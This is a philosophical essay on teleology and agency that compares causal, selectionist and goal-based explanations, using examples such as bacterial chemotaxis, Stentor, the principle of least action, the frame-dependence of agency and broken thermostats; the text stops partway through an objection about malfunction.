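Sehon denies that beliefs and desires are causes mainly because he expects physical science to supply a complete causal history of every bodily movement. If Joan's desire were also a cause, it would have to be identical with something in her brain, and he argues that it isn't. Stoutland replies that we always explain a thing under some description. Physics can explain why an object fell from a window, but not why somebody jumped. Similarly, neuroscience explains how Joan's muscles contracted, and her reason explains why she went to the kitchen. Both explanations can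 be causal because they answer different questions.

Stoutland agrees with Davidson that reasons are causes, but he rejects the claim that a strict physical law must underlie each of them. Suppose Klaus gives money to a beggar because he thinks she is poor, although she is rich and only acting. His belief was enough to make him give, but it does not follow that he would give again, even in the same circumstances. If this is right, reasons can be causes without being reducible to physics, which removes much of the motive for Sehon's position.

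Stoutland also denies that every reason is a goal. A man waves to a friend because the friend waved first, not to achieve anything further. Sehon could say that he waves in order to greet his friend. Stoutland would answer that greeting is what the man is doing, while the friend's wave is why he is doing it. If he waves to stop a taxi, however, his reason is a further end.

### Acting for the sake of something

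Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, defends the broader claim that a final cause is what makes behaviour intentional. He starts from Aristotle's example of a creditor who goes to the market on other business and happens to meet his debtor, who repays him. The creditor wanted his money back, and the meeting had ordinary causes, but he did not go to the market for the sake of the money, so he recovered it by accident.

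In another case, a doctor taps a patient's knee, and the patient, who hopes that his reflexes are normal, is pleased to see his leg rise. He moved his leg and got what he wanted, yet he didn't move it intentionally. According to Huoranszki, adding an inner act of will would not help explain what makes a movement intentional. A person can't will that a table should move, but can only will to *move* the table. Moving the table is already an intentional action, so the act of will presupposes what it was meant to explain.

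A causalist can deal with the creditor and the patient more easily than with the climber. The creditor's wish for his money did not cause him to go to the market, and the tap, not the patient's hope, caused his kick. Huoranszki also points out that Socrates stayed in Athens intentionally after the court condemned him, and that staying somewhere need not involve causing any movement. But a decision can also cause someone to stay.

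Unlike many defenders of purposes in action, Huoranszki does not think that an agent has to represent its goal. He finds it incredible that spiders and bees have desires and intentions, but he thinks they act intentionally. He therefore has to distinguish intentional actions from other processes that occur for the sake of an end, such as a heart pumping to supply the body with oxygen or a runner sweating to cool down. His solution is that an agent who acts intentionally is also *trying* to do something. To try, for him, is to do everything one can in the circumstances for the sake of an end, as when someone tries to light a room by flipping a switch. It is not a mental effort that comes before the movement.

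This describes the difference between flipping a switch and sweating but doesn't explain it. Huoranszki says that a spider tries to spin a web in his study. If trying requires no representation of the goal, it is unclear why a runner's body is not also trying to cool itself. A causalist can say that desires and beliefs guide the runner's legs but not her sweat glands. The causalist must then either credit spiders with something like desires or agree with Sehon that spiders don't really act for ends.

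### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill suggests that the two sides, which he calls Mentalists and Teleologists, are describing different things. Both accept that beliefs are among the causes of action. For a Mentalist such as Davidson, Sarah's fondness for lilies is Ashwin's reason for acting because he acts on a state of mind with that content. For a Teleologist, it is his reason because actions like his normally achieve their purpose only when the other person likes lilies. Millikan explains "normally" by how such actions succeeded in the past, and Stout by what they are suited to bring about.

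In Butterfill's view, the Teleologist is right about actions we perform without considering our reasons. For example, someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without knowing whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver wait. The Mentalist is right about actions we perform partly because we are aware of a reason for them.

Butterfill's evidence for unreflective purposes comes from experiments on rats by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution, which it liked. The experimenters then made it ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and kept it away from the solution until it had recovered. When the rat next had the chance, it pressed the lever as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. It stopped only after it had received some solution and shown its aversion. Butterfill argues that a mere association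 between the lever and a disliked outcome would have reduced the pressing from the start. He infers that the rat was still pressing in order to get sugar, because it hadn't yet found out that it no longer liked it. In this simplified form, the result would also fit a habit that continues until the outcome is unexpectedly unpleasant. Butterfill notes that the real experiments had controls he leaves out, and that someone may yet explain the results by association.

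For actions that depend on awareness of reasons, Butterfill imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom has a purpose and is irrational by his own standards. Butterfill argues that a Teleologist can't say this, because reasons that are normal conditions for an action's success always count in its favour. A Teleologist might answer that showing off has often impressed people who enjoy risk, and that Tom's action fails to meet this normal condition. But the same would be true of a driver who wrongly believed that Ayesha enjoyed risk, and he would be mistaken, not irrational. To distinguish the two drivers, we need to know what each thinks.

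The proposal does not solve the problem of deviant chains. Butterfill requires that the agent be aware of the reason as a reason, and that this awareness help to cause the action. But the climber knows that the weight and danger count in favour of letting go, and his awareness of this loosens his grip. Whether the agent is a rat or a climber, the purpose has to guide the behaviour as well as trigger it.

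## Whether explanation by ends adds anything to explanation by causes

A biochemist can name the proteins that make a bacterium swim towards glucose. She can also say that it swims that way in order to get glucose. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether the second statement explains anything once she has a full account of how the proteins work. This question is separate from whether goals are real, since someone could believe that the bacterium really has the goal of getting glucose and still think that the proteins fully explain why it swims that way.

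### Means that depend on goals

The philosopher Denis Walsh argues in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) that explanation by ends does add something to explanation by causes. In his view, the two have the same structure. Each needs a pattern of dependence that holds over a range of conditions, and a description that makes the pattern intelligible. In a causal explanation, the effect depends on the mechanism, and the description shows how the mechanism produces it. In a teleological explanation, the means depend on the goal, and the description shows how the means help to attain it. Walsh concludes that each explanation is complete in its own right and that replacing either with the other loses something. He therefore rejects Jaegwon Kim's principle that one event can't have two complete and independent explanations.

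Nahas illustrates the pattern with a contrast from William James. If someone puts a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo looks for another way round if something blocks his way to Juliet.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, states the dependence as two conditionals. Suppose that an animal does A in order to attain G. Then, other things being equal:

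- if attaining G had required B instead of A, the animal would have done B; and
- if the animal had had a different goal, one that required B, it would have done B.

A cheetah turns left after a gazelle, but it would have turned right if the gazelle had. An experimenter can test this by changing the circumstances while keeping the goal the same, and can test whether the behaviour depends on the goal by changing the goal. Fulda points out that an amoeba hunting other microbes shows a similar pattern, although it engulfs its prey and has no legs or teeth.

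Walsh and Fulda's ecological account of agency defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another. A goal is a state that a system reliably attains by adjusting what it does. The system's repertoire is the range of things it can do, and affordances are features of its situation that help or hinder it. Glucose affords nourishment to a bacterium that can digest it, though chemists can describe the molecule without mentioning food. On this account, the goal explains why the bacterium would have reached the glucose by another route if the first had failed. The goal also supplies a norm, because some responses suit it in the circumstances and others don't.

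Fulda's view resembles Sehon's claim that reasons explain actions without causing them, but it extends to organisms without minds. Fulda accepts that physical causes produce every movement a bacterium makes. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey, milk and water consist of different molecules, but physicists use the same large-scale equations to describe how they flow, without tracking the molecules. The comparison is good evidence that a science can need concepts its smaller-scale theories lack, but not that any of those concepts has to be teleological, since honey's slow flow has no goal.

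Fulda concedes that the ecological account does not explain the machinery that makes agency possible. He proposes combining it with the organisational account, so that the ecological concepts identify the pattern, while closure of constraints explains how living bodies produce it.

### Selection and mechanism

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, think that Walsh and his colleagues treat goal-directed behaviour as an explanation when it is something biologists have to explain. They think biologists can already explain it in two ways, by natural selection, which explains why organisms have the behaviour, and by mechanisms, which explain how it works.

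Critics of explanation by ends give the example of a healing wound. Saying that the wound closes because the body pursues the goal of healing doesn't let biologists predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour, and no instrument detects that goal. Biologists learn more by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell division, because they can alter each signal and see what happens.

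In 2022 Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that mechanisms can't explain how organisms adjust to context. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that a biologist can include more of the context in the mechanism. A stem cell, for example, turns into different kinds of cell in different tissues. Its genes and chemical signals from the surrounding tissue can together explain this, though its genes alone can't. The same approach works when a whole affects its parts. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and the channels change the voltage. This feedback is complicated, but calling the voltage an agent wouldn't help explain it.

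Critics who think explanation by ends adds nothing also explain apparent choices by their causes. *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. One can call this a decision, but the bacterium is also switching between two stable states, as some mixtures of chemicals in a dish switch between stable patterns.

This reply seriously weakens Fulda's claim that a mechanistic explanation of the bacterium's path doesn't account for what the bacterium would have done under different conditions. A list of the events that actually happened wouldn't account for that, but a good model of the mechanism would, because a biologist can change the conditions in the model. Fulda can still say that the goal identifies what all these possible responses have in common.

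But DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they say that goal-directedness in simple organisms is just adaptation. A stag's antlers are an adaptation, but they don't pursue anything. Selection explains both antlers and hunting, so something else must make hunting goal-directed. Elsewhere in the paper they mention selection together with feedback, which is a better answer.

DiFrisco and Gawne also suspect that people see agency in bacteria because people see it everywhere. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a box, and most viewers describe a chase or a rescue. In a 2020 experiment by Roberts and colleagues, even people who rejected false teleological claims on reflection, such as that the ozone layer exists to protect the Earth, tended to accept them when they had about three seconds to answer. These results are a reason to distrust first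 impressions, but DiFrisco and Gawne accept that they don't show that a particular attribution is wrong.

### Ball's reply

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that agency arises from mechanisms that selection produced, but argues that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. A biochemist could describe how a leaf absorbs light and splits water without using the word "photosynthesis", but photosynthesis would still be real. Similarly, selection gave animals eyes, but nobody can explain vision without optics and neuroscience.

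Ball adds that selection explains very little about any particular chase. It leads us to expect that foxes chase hares, but not that this hungry fox will chase this hare. The fox may think it has no chance, or it may have cubs to look after. Since we could tell an adaptive story whatever the fox did, adaptation alone doesn't let us predict what it will do. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set goals, rank them and resolve conflicts between them.

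Much of this is compatible with what DiFrisco and Gawne believe. They don't rely on selection alone, and they would explain the fox's decision by what happens in its brain. Ball's reply defends the reality of agency well, but it doesn't support Walsh's claim that goals explain in a way that causes can't, and on that question Ball is closer to his opponents.

One of Ball's examples is also mistaken. DiFrisco and Gawne include a version of the Heider and Simmel film in which the shapes are a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Ball says that the phage's pursuit has a goal just as the fox's does. But phages can't swim. They drift until they bump into a bacterium, and if somebody moved the bacterium, the phage would not turn to follow it. A white blood cell hunting a bacterium, which is one of Fulda's examples, would have supported his point. Telling the two cases apart takes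 an experiment or some knowledge of the mechanism.

The theory that Ball wants doesn't exist yet. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes the questions it would have to answer, including how organisms determine their goals and whether anyone can measure how much agency a thing has. Sultan tells the magazine that biological agency is not "spooky" and can be tested. Okasha replies that the word "agency" often seems "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", which biologists have always recognised.

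### Feedback in a swimming bacterium

*E. coli* is a good test because biologists understand its steering well. The protein CheA passes phosphate to another protein, CheY, which then makes the cell's motors reverse, and the cell tumbles. When food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, CheA becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less often and keeps going in the same direction.

Without adaptation, a cell in a rich broth would stay at low activity and have trouble detecting an even richer patch. An enzyme called CheR raises the activity again by adding small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags.

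A simplified model needs only two equations. Let *a* be the activity, *m* the amount of tagging and *c* the effect of the food, all in arbitrary units:

a = m − c

dm/dt = r − ba

Here *r* is the rate at which CheR adds tags, and *b* measures how strongly activity speeds up their removal. The tagging stops changing only when a = r/b. Since *c* doesn't appear in that result, the activity returns to the same level in any constant concentration of food.

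Suppose that *r* and *b* are both 0.5 per minute, so that the resting activity is 1. If the food's effect suddenly rises by 0.4, the activity falls to 0.6. The shortfall then shrinks as 0.4 × exp(−0.5t). After two minutes the activity is back to about 0.85, and after ten minutes it is within 0.3 per cent of its resting level.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the amount of tagging reflects the sum of past errors. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* reports that Yi and colleagues showed integral feedback accounts for perfect adaptation in bacteria. A thermostat that heats in proportion to the error works less well, because it leaves the room slightly too cold in a steady draught. The bacterium keeps adding tags as long as any shortfall remains.

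Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested how robust this is by changing the amounts of the proteins in the cells. The cells' resting behaviour and adaptation time varied a great deal, but they returned to the resting level just as precisely. The same holds in the model, where doubling *b* halves the resting activity to 0.5 and makes the cell adapt twice as fast, but activity still returns exactly to 0.5. In other experiments, cells could still navigate when researchers raised the amounts of all the steering proteins together by up to 6.6 times.

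Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, built a detailed molecular model that adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of food concentration. Real cells take about ten minutes to adapt to a strong dose of the amino acid aspartate (1 millimole per litre) and a few seconds to adapt to a weak one, according to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*. But in the experiments reported in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, cells adapted gradually less precisely as the stimulus became stronger, for every attractant tested.

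The mechanism explains why the activity returns to the same level from many different starting points, which is the kind of pattern that Walsh and Fulda attribute to goals. Studying the mechanism also reveals that the cell falls short of its resting activity after a strong stimulus, which someone who knew only that the cell "aims" at that level would have no reason to expect.

But a cell returns to its resting activity in a poor broth as well as a rich one, so that activity isn't its goal. The cell seems to be after food. To explain how it reaches food, biologists also have to consider how its swimming changes what its receptors detect. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that this effect can keep a moving cell away from its resting state. According to field theory, the cell's direction comes from the gradient in the water.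 All of these are still causal explanations.

The equations leave out the difference between success and failure. Imagine a mutant in which food *raises* the activity, so that a = m + c. Its activity would still return to exactly r/b after every change, so it would adapt as well as a normal cell. But it would tumble more as it approached food and less as it moved away, so it would tend to drift away from food and starve. The equations don't include a standard by which this is a mistake, but if the cell's goal is to get food, the mutant is plainly doing badly. DiFrisco and Gawne can reach the same verdict by citing history, since selection favoured this machinery for bringing cells to food. Appealing to a goal has an advantage over appealing to selection only for an organism without the right history, such as Millikan's accidental double.

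### The Stentor experiment

Fulda also cites a 2019 experiment by Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena on *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds. It anchors itself to a surface and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs called cilia. In the early twentieth century the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that if he kept irritating one, it bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off.

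Many biologists stopped believing Jennings's account after a later attempt to repeat his work failed. But that attempt used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which spends much more of its time swimming. Dexter and his colleagues obtained the species Jennings had studied, released tiny plastic beads near the cells' mouths and filmed the response. Individual cells varied a lot, and some skipped steps, but Jennings had been broadly right. The cells usually bent or changed the beating of their cilia before they contracted or detached. The choice between contracting and detaching looked like the toss of a fair coin. If each toss is independent, about one cell in eight will contract three times in a row before it does anything else.

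The experiment shows that a cell without a nervous system can respond differently to the same irritant as the irritation continues. A fixed table of stimuli and responses can't describe this, so the cell must keep some record of what has happened to it. Fulda thinks the cell has a repertoire of responses that it uses to get away from the beads. But a cell that merely moved through a series of internal states as irritation built up would behave the same way, and DiFrisco and Gawne would look for those states.

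A better test of Fulda's first conditional would vary which response gets rid of the beads. If bending stopped working and contracting began to work, a cell trying to escape the beads should come to contract sooner, whereas a cell with a fixed series of states would go through the same steps as before.

The coin toss also shows a limit to what a goal can explain. Avoiding the beads could explain why a cell contracts or detaches instead of continuing to feed, but not why it contracts on one occasion and detaches on another, because both get it away from the beads. Any explanation of that difference must come from the state of the cell at the time.

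### The principle of least action

In a famous case from physics, one can explain the same motion from its endpoints or from moment to moment. Nahas notes that philosophers have connected this case with teleology since at least Leibniz.

Someone throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. Newton's second law gives the change in the ball's speed at each instant. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and there is no air resistance, the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, slows steadily, reaches a height of 5 metres after one second and falls back.

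The principle of least action starts with the throw and the catch. For any imaginable path between them, a physicist can calculate a quantity called the action, which is the energy of motion minus the energy of height, added up over the two seconds:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

For paths of the form h = At(2 − t), where *A* is the greatest height in metres, the action is (4/3)(A² − 10A).

| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
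|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −32 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32 |

The action is lowest for the path that reaches 5 metres, which is the one that Newton's law gives. This is no accident. If we shift the path slightly, by an amount δh that is zero at the throw and the catch, the action changes by

δS = −∫ (mh″ + mg) δh dt,

where h″ is the ball's acceleration. For this to be zero whatever small shift we choose, mh″ must equal −mg at every instant, and that is Newton's law. The argument also runs in the other direction. (In some problems the true path doesn't have the least action, but small shifts still leave its action unchanged to a first approximation.)

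The two methods give the same motions, so an explanation can mention where something ends up without implying that it has a purpose or that the future acts on the past. The ball doesn't compare paths. The physicist chose the catch as one of the facts to start from, and would use a different endpoint if a gust of wind blew the ball aside.

The equivalence in physics doesn't show that goals in biology are only another way of writing down causes. It is a theorem about two complete descriptions of a motion, and no such theorem connects "it swims there to get glucose" with the equations for CheA and CheR. Nobody could work out the rates of those enzymes from the goal, and a cell with quite different enzymes could have the same goal. The principle in its standard form also doesn't apply to a swimming bacterium, because it leaves out friction with the water, which dominates the motion of anything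 so small.

Biology also has explanations that don't depend on the route to the outcome. Nahas discusses Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. Suppose 40 males and 60 females have 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the average male has three young and the average female has two. Parents who produce more sons will then tend to have more grandchildren, and the proportion of males will rise. If males were more common, parents who produced more daughters would have the advantage. The population ends up near equal numbers wherever it starts, even though that is nobody's goal.

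Walsh and Fulda therefore need to show more than that the same outcome would have come about by another route. Nahas responds on their behalf by comparing a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with a mouse going there for cheese. The ball can only roll down, whereas the mouse might take fright halfway and jump out. The mouse can change its goal, and its behaviour will change to match. This is Fulda's second conditional, and it is a better sign of an end than the first, since marbles and sex ratios don't satisfy it. A thermostat does satisfy it whenever somebody turns the dial, but then the new goal comes from outside.

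Even so, a complete model of the mouse's brain would predict the jump as well as the walk towards the cheese. The goal adds no cause that the model lacks. But as with the machine that replaces a patient's kidneys, a prediction based on the goal can still hold when the mechanism is different, for instance in a rat. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think explanations by goals can be shorter and easier to compute than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. *Mind Everywhere* likewise defends attributing goals well beyond animals with brains on the basis of the experiments this approach inspires, but allows that causes alone may best explain simple regulation such as homeostasis.

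## Whether there is a fact about which goal a system has, and when it errs

Keeping the blood at 90 per cent water is only one way to describe the goal that kidneys serve. The goal could instead be described as stopping cells from swelling, or as keeping the body alive. If none of these descriptions is more correct than the others, it is hard to see why a fall to 85 per cent water would count as a failure.

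### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without making choices that the system itself leaves open. They adapt an earlier definition, which Barandiaran helped to write. An agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. Applying each condition takes a choice, and Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame:

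- **A boundary between the agent and its surroundings.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person in some activities.
- **A set of causal variables.** A wall falls over when a wrecking ball hits it. Anyone who considers causes outside the wall will say that the ball and its operator were the source of the movement.
- **A principle for deciding which goals count.** Without one, a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.
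- **A standard of adaptation.** A program that reacts differently to different inputs is adapting if any change in its output counts. It isn't adapting if one thinks of it as following a single fixed rule.

Some of the choices that Abel and colleagues call arbitrary are less troubling than that word suggests. Where we draw the boundary determines which thing we are asking about. A person weighs more with the stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of choice. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, and say their argument doesn't depend on it alone. The standard of adaptation affects only whether we use a word, since everybody can agree on what the program does with each input. The principle for deciding which goals count matters more, because it affects both whether we attribute a goal and which one.

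### Choosing the variables

The point about causal variables comes from Kenton's test for agency, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate it with a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

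pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9, this comes to 0.70, compared with 0.30 for heading left. If the experimenters then put the cheese mostly on the left, so that *q* is 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. The same happens if they keep *q* at 0.9 but make the ice so slippery that *p* is 0.25, because the mouse now has to head left to slide right. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not change size if somebody widens the pipe.

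The method can also separate means from ends. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted the right-hand square only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure labels every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

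The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint shapes a thermometer, and the thermometer reads correctly or incorrectly. Three people model this with different variables and arrive at different labels.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
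| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Abel and colleagues say that some choices of variables will reveal an agent where other plausible choices rule one out. The thermometer is not an example of this, because all three models contain somebody choosing something for a purpose. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds the designer's choice in the next variable the blueprint affects, and one who leaves out the readings finds the goal in the last variable before the readings. Anyone with the full model could work out in advance what the other two will find. A modeller who left out everything the designer cared about might find no agent, but would have missed one. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about their score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. A low score means the chosen variables provide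 little evidence of a goal, but the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with goals that a system can't affect. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches hard. If pursuing a goal just means doing whatever would best achieve it, then everything pursues every goal that lies beyond its influence. By that definition, a stone that can't move is pursuing cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whether it goes left or right is pursuing the goal of collecting black holes.

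MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for goals it can't affect, which answers the examples of the empty maze and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may deal with the stone, but they think whether it deals with the black hole depends on how one sets up the model, since the mouse's choice does affect which way it goes. The theorem as stated may not cover that case, but the formula behind it does. Both directions have the same utility *U*, so exp(βU) is the same for both whatever the mouse's skill β. The predicted chance of each direction is therefore one half, and the score is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0.

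Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the mouse's score of zero in the empty maze is also the highest that any behaviour could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, and a hungry mouse and an indifferent one might well move in the same way through a maze without cheese. But an experimenter could put cheese in the maze the next day and see which of them goes to it. The example shows that we can't learn a system's goal by watching it where its choices make no difference, but this doesn't mean that it has no goal.

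### How finely to state a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the harder question of which goal an ordinary mouse has when it does find cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Likewise, a tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, it is difficult to distinguish a goal with several conditions from one that adds another condition to them.

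An experimenter could answer many of these questions. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for example, whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and which part it would go for if somebody separated out the proteins. Other questions probably have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether someone whose goal is to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal right to it, but nothing in a mouse's brain or behaviour is likely to distinguish owning cheese from having it. So a mouse's goal can be indefinite in some respects, just as a cloud has no exact edge, and it can still be a fact that the mouse is after food and not the left-hand wall.

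Their example of two mice raises a different problem. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they choose their moves at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival heading away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use don't allow this circular dependence. Other methods do, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

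This is a serious obstacle to measuring goals among people or AI systems that respond to one another. But Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. A chess player, for example, may be unable to tell whether a sacrifice is a bluff even though her opponent knows.

If the mice cooperate, so that both benefit when either finds the cheese, it is unclear how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a person and a robot with a shared goal, and it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They consider this a mistake and leave its correction to later work. The procedure would presumably also treat the two mice as one agent, but it would still identify cheese as their goal.

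Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because many different sets of numbers can serve the same goal. But the experiment doesn't show that there was no fact about which task a network had learned. Unless the tasks were very alike, one could find out by giving the network examples from both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly.

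### The comparison with velocity

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework somebody used to study it. We can test whether this makes goals less objective by comparing them with velocity. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100, she moves at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and neither figure is her "real" speed. Speed is still objective, because everyone who measures from the track gets 105, and adding the speed of the train converts one figure into the other. Some facts are also the same in both frames. If a second passenger is walking at 3 kilometres an hour in the same direction, the first is 2 kilometres an hour faster whether one measures from the carriage or the track.

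So something can be relative to a frame without being subjective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) argues this about agents. Its definition of an agent depends on what counts as outside the system, which states count as the same object, how far ahead one looks and how the system maintains itself. It denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect", and compares two systems only when the same choices apply to both, much as one would measure the speeds of two trains from the same track.

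The choice of variables in the thermometer example works in a similar way. Once the variables are chosen, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the full model predicts what the smaller ones will show. But Abel and colleagues' frames also include choices that don't work this way. They leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work, and they give no rule for choosing between frames or converting one into another. Someone who says that a rock has the goal of looking like a rock is using a looser definition of "goal", not measuring the same quantity from a different position. Two cooks who disagree about whether tomatoes are vegetables will count different numbers of vegetables in the kitchen, but this doesn't make number relative in the way that velocity is.

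Some facts stay the same across frames. If the mouse would turn round when the cheese moved, that is true however anyone defines an agent, and any accurate model that includes both the cheese and the mouse's movements will predict it. Such facts rule out many goals but may leave more than one.

### Projecting the mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues more broadly that people who treat purpose as an inherent property of a thing are projecting their own minds onto it. When we ask how something will reach an end, we use our brain's ability to plan without noticing, so purpose seems to be a simple feature of the thing. This can lead to false predictions. Someone who thinks that water runs downhill in order to reach the bottom may expect it to avoid hollows on the way, but water can't look ahead, so it collects in puddles.

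Yudkowsky also warns against confusing an agent's goal with the evolutionary reason why it has that goal. Selection favoured mothers who loved their children, but a mother who pulls her child off a railway line is trying to save the child, not to spread her genes.

The puddle is a good argument against attributing goals to water because the attribution led to a wrong prediction. The same test can favour attributing a goal, since a mouse that wants cheese at the bottom of a hill will often climb out of a hollow to reach it. The example of the mother even requires a fact about which goal she has, because otherwise replacing that goal with another would not be a mistake. Yudkowsky denies only that things without minds have purposes. Millikan and the defenders of the organisational account would reply that they aren't projecting a mind, because they have defined purposes that don't involve one.

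Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, describes seeing human minds and bodies where there are none as a "false positive" bias. An attribution can be a false positive only if attributions can be correct or incorrect.

### The stuck thermostat

Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be understood as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Suppose the dial has come loose, so the thermostat keeps the room at 20 even when the owner turns the dial to 23. It passes Nagel's tests for having 20 degrees as its goal, because the room returns to that temperature from above or below and after every disturbance. The utility function that best predicts the temperature also peaks at 20, so by either method the thermostat is working perfectly.

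A theory that identifies goals by prediction can allow for occasional mistakes. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, cheese is still the best guess at what it wants, and the remaining 20 per cent are errors. But the theory can't allow for constant failure, because a mouse that always goes the wrong way looks just like a mouse that succeeds in avoiding cheese.

To say that the thermostat is broken, we have to consider something besides the temperature, most obviously what the owner wants. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result by treating the thermostat and the process that created it as one system. They imagine that somebody converts a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so by their definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about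 the change, so the larger system counts as an agent. The designers would also have secured the dial. The larger system therefore has a standard that the thermostat alone lacks. The same issue arises when an AI system learns a goal that its trainers did not intend.

But intentions can conflict. A landlord might have disconnected the dial to save fuel. The thermostat then does what he intended, but not what the tenant intended by turning the dial to 23. Both of these are facts, but there seems to be no further fact about whether the thermostat is really broken.

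### A heart that has never pumped

Nobody sets a goal for a natural heart, so an account of its failures needs some other standard. Suppose a baby's heart is so deformed that it has never pumped, and a machine circulates her blood.

If God designed hearts to pump, as Aquinas would have said, her heart fails by its designer's standard. The same reasoning works for an artificial heart that leaves the factory broken, since its makers intended it to pump. But anyone who thinks natural hearts have no designer can't explain her heart's failure this way.

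On Cummins's causal-role account, pumping is not the function of the baby's heart, because her heart can't pump and we explain how oxygen reaches her tissues by describing what the machine does. Cummins couldn't explain why her heart is faulty by adding that it is unlike most hearts, because an exceptionally strong heart is unlike most hearts too. And if a disease weakened nearly every heart, weak hearts would be typical but still faulty.

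The organisational account works well for a heart that weakens in middle age. But the baby's heart has never helped maintain her body, so it doesn't meet the account's first condition for having a function. A defender could say that her heart belongs to a type of part that helps maintain other bodies with the same organisation. But the standard would then come from those other bodies, and the account was attractive because it drew the standard from a living thing's own activity.

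Selected-effect theories seem to explain malfunction best. On these theories, a baby's heart that has never pumped is still for pumping, because her ancestors' hearts pumped. Neander and Millikan both regard this ability to explain malfunction as a major advantage of their approach.

In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the advantage is an illusion. His objection goes roughly as follows:

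1. A trait has a selected-effect function because it belongs to a class that selection favoured for doing something.
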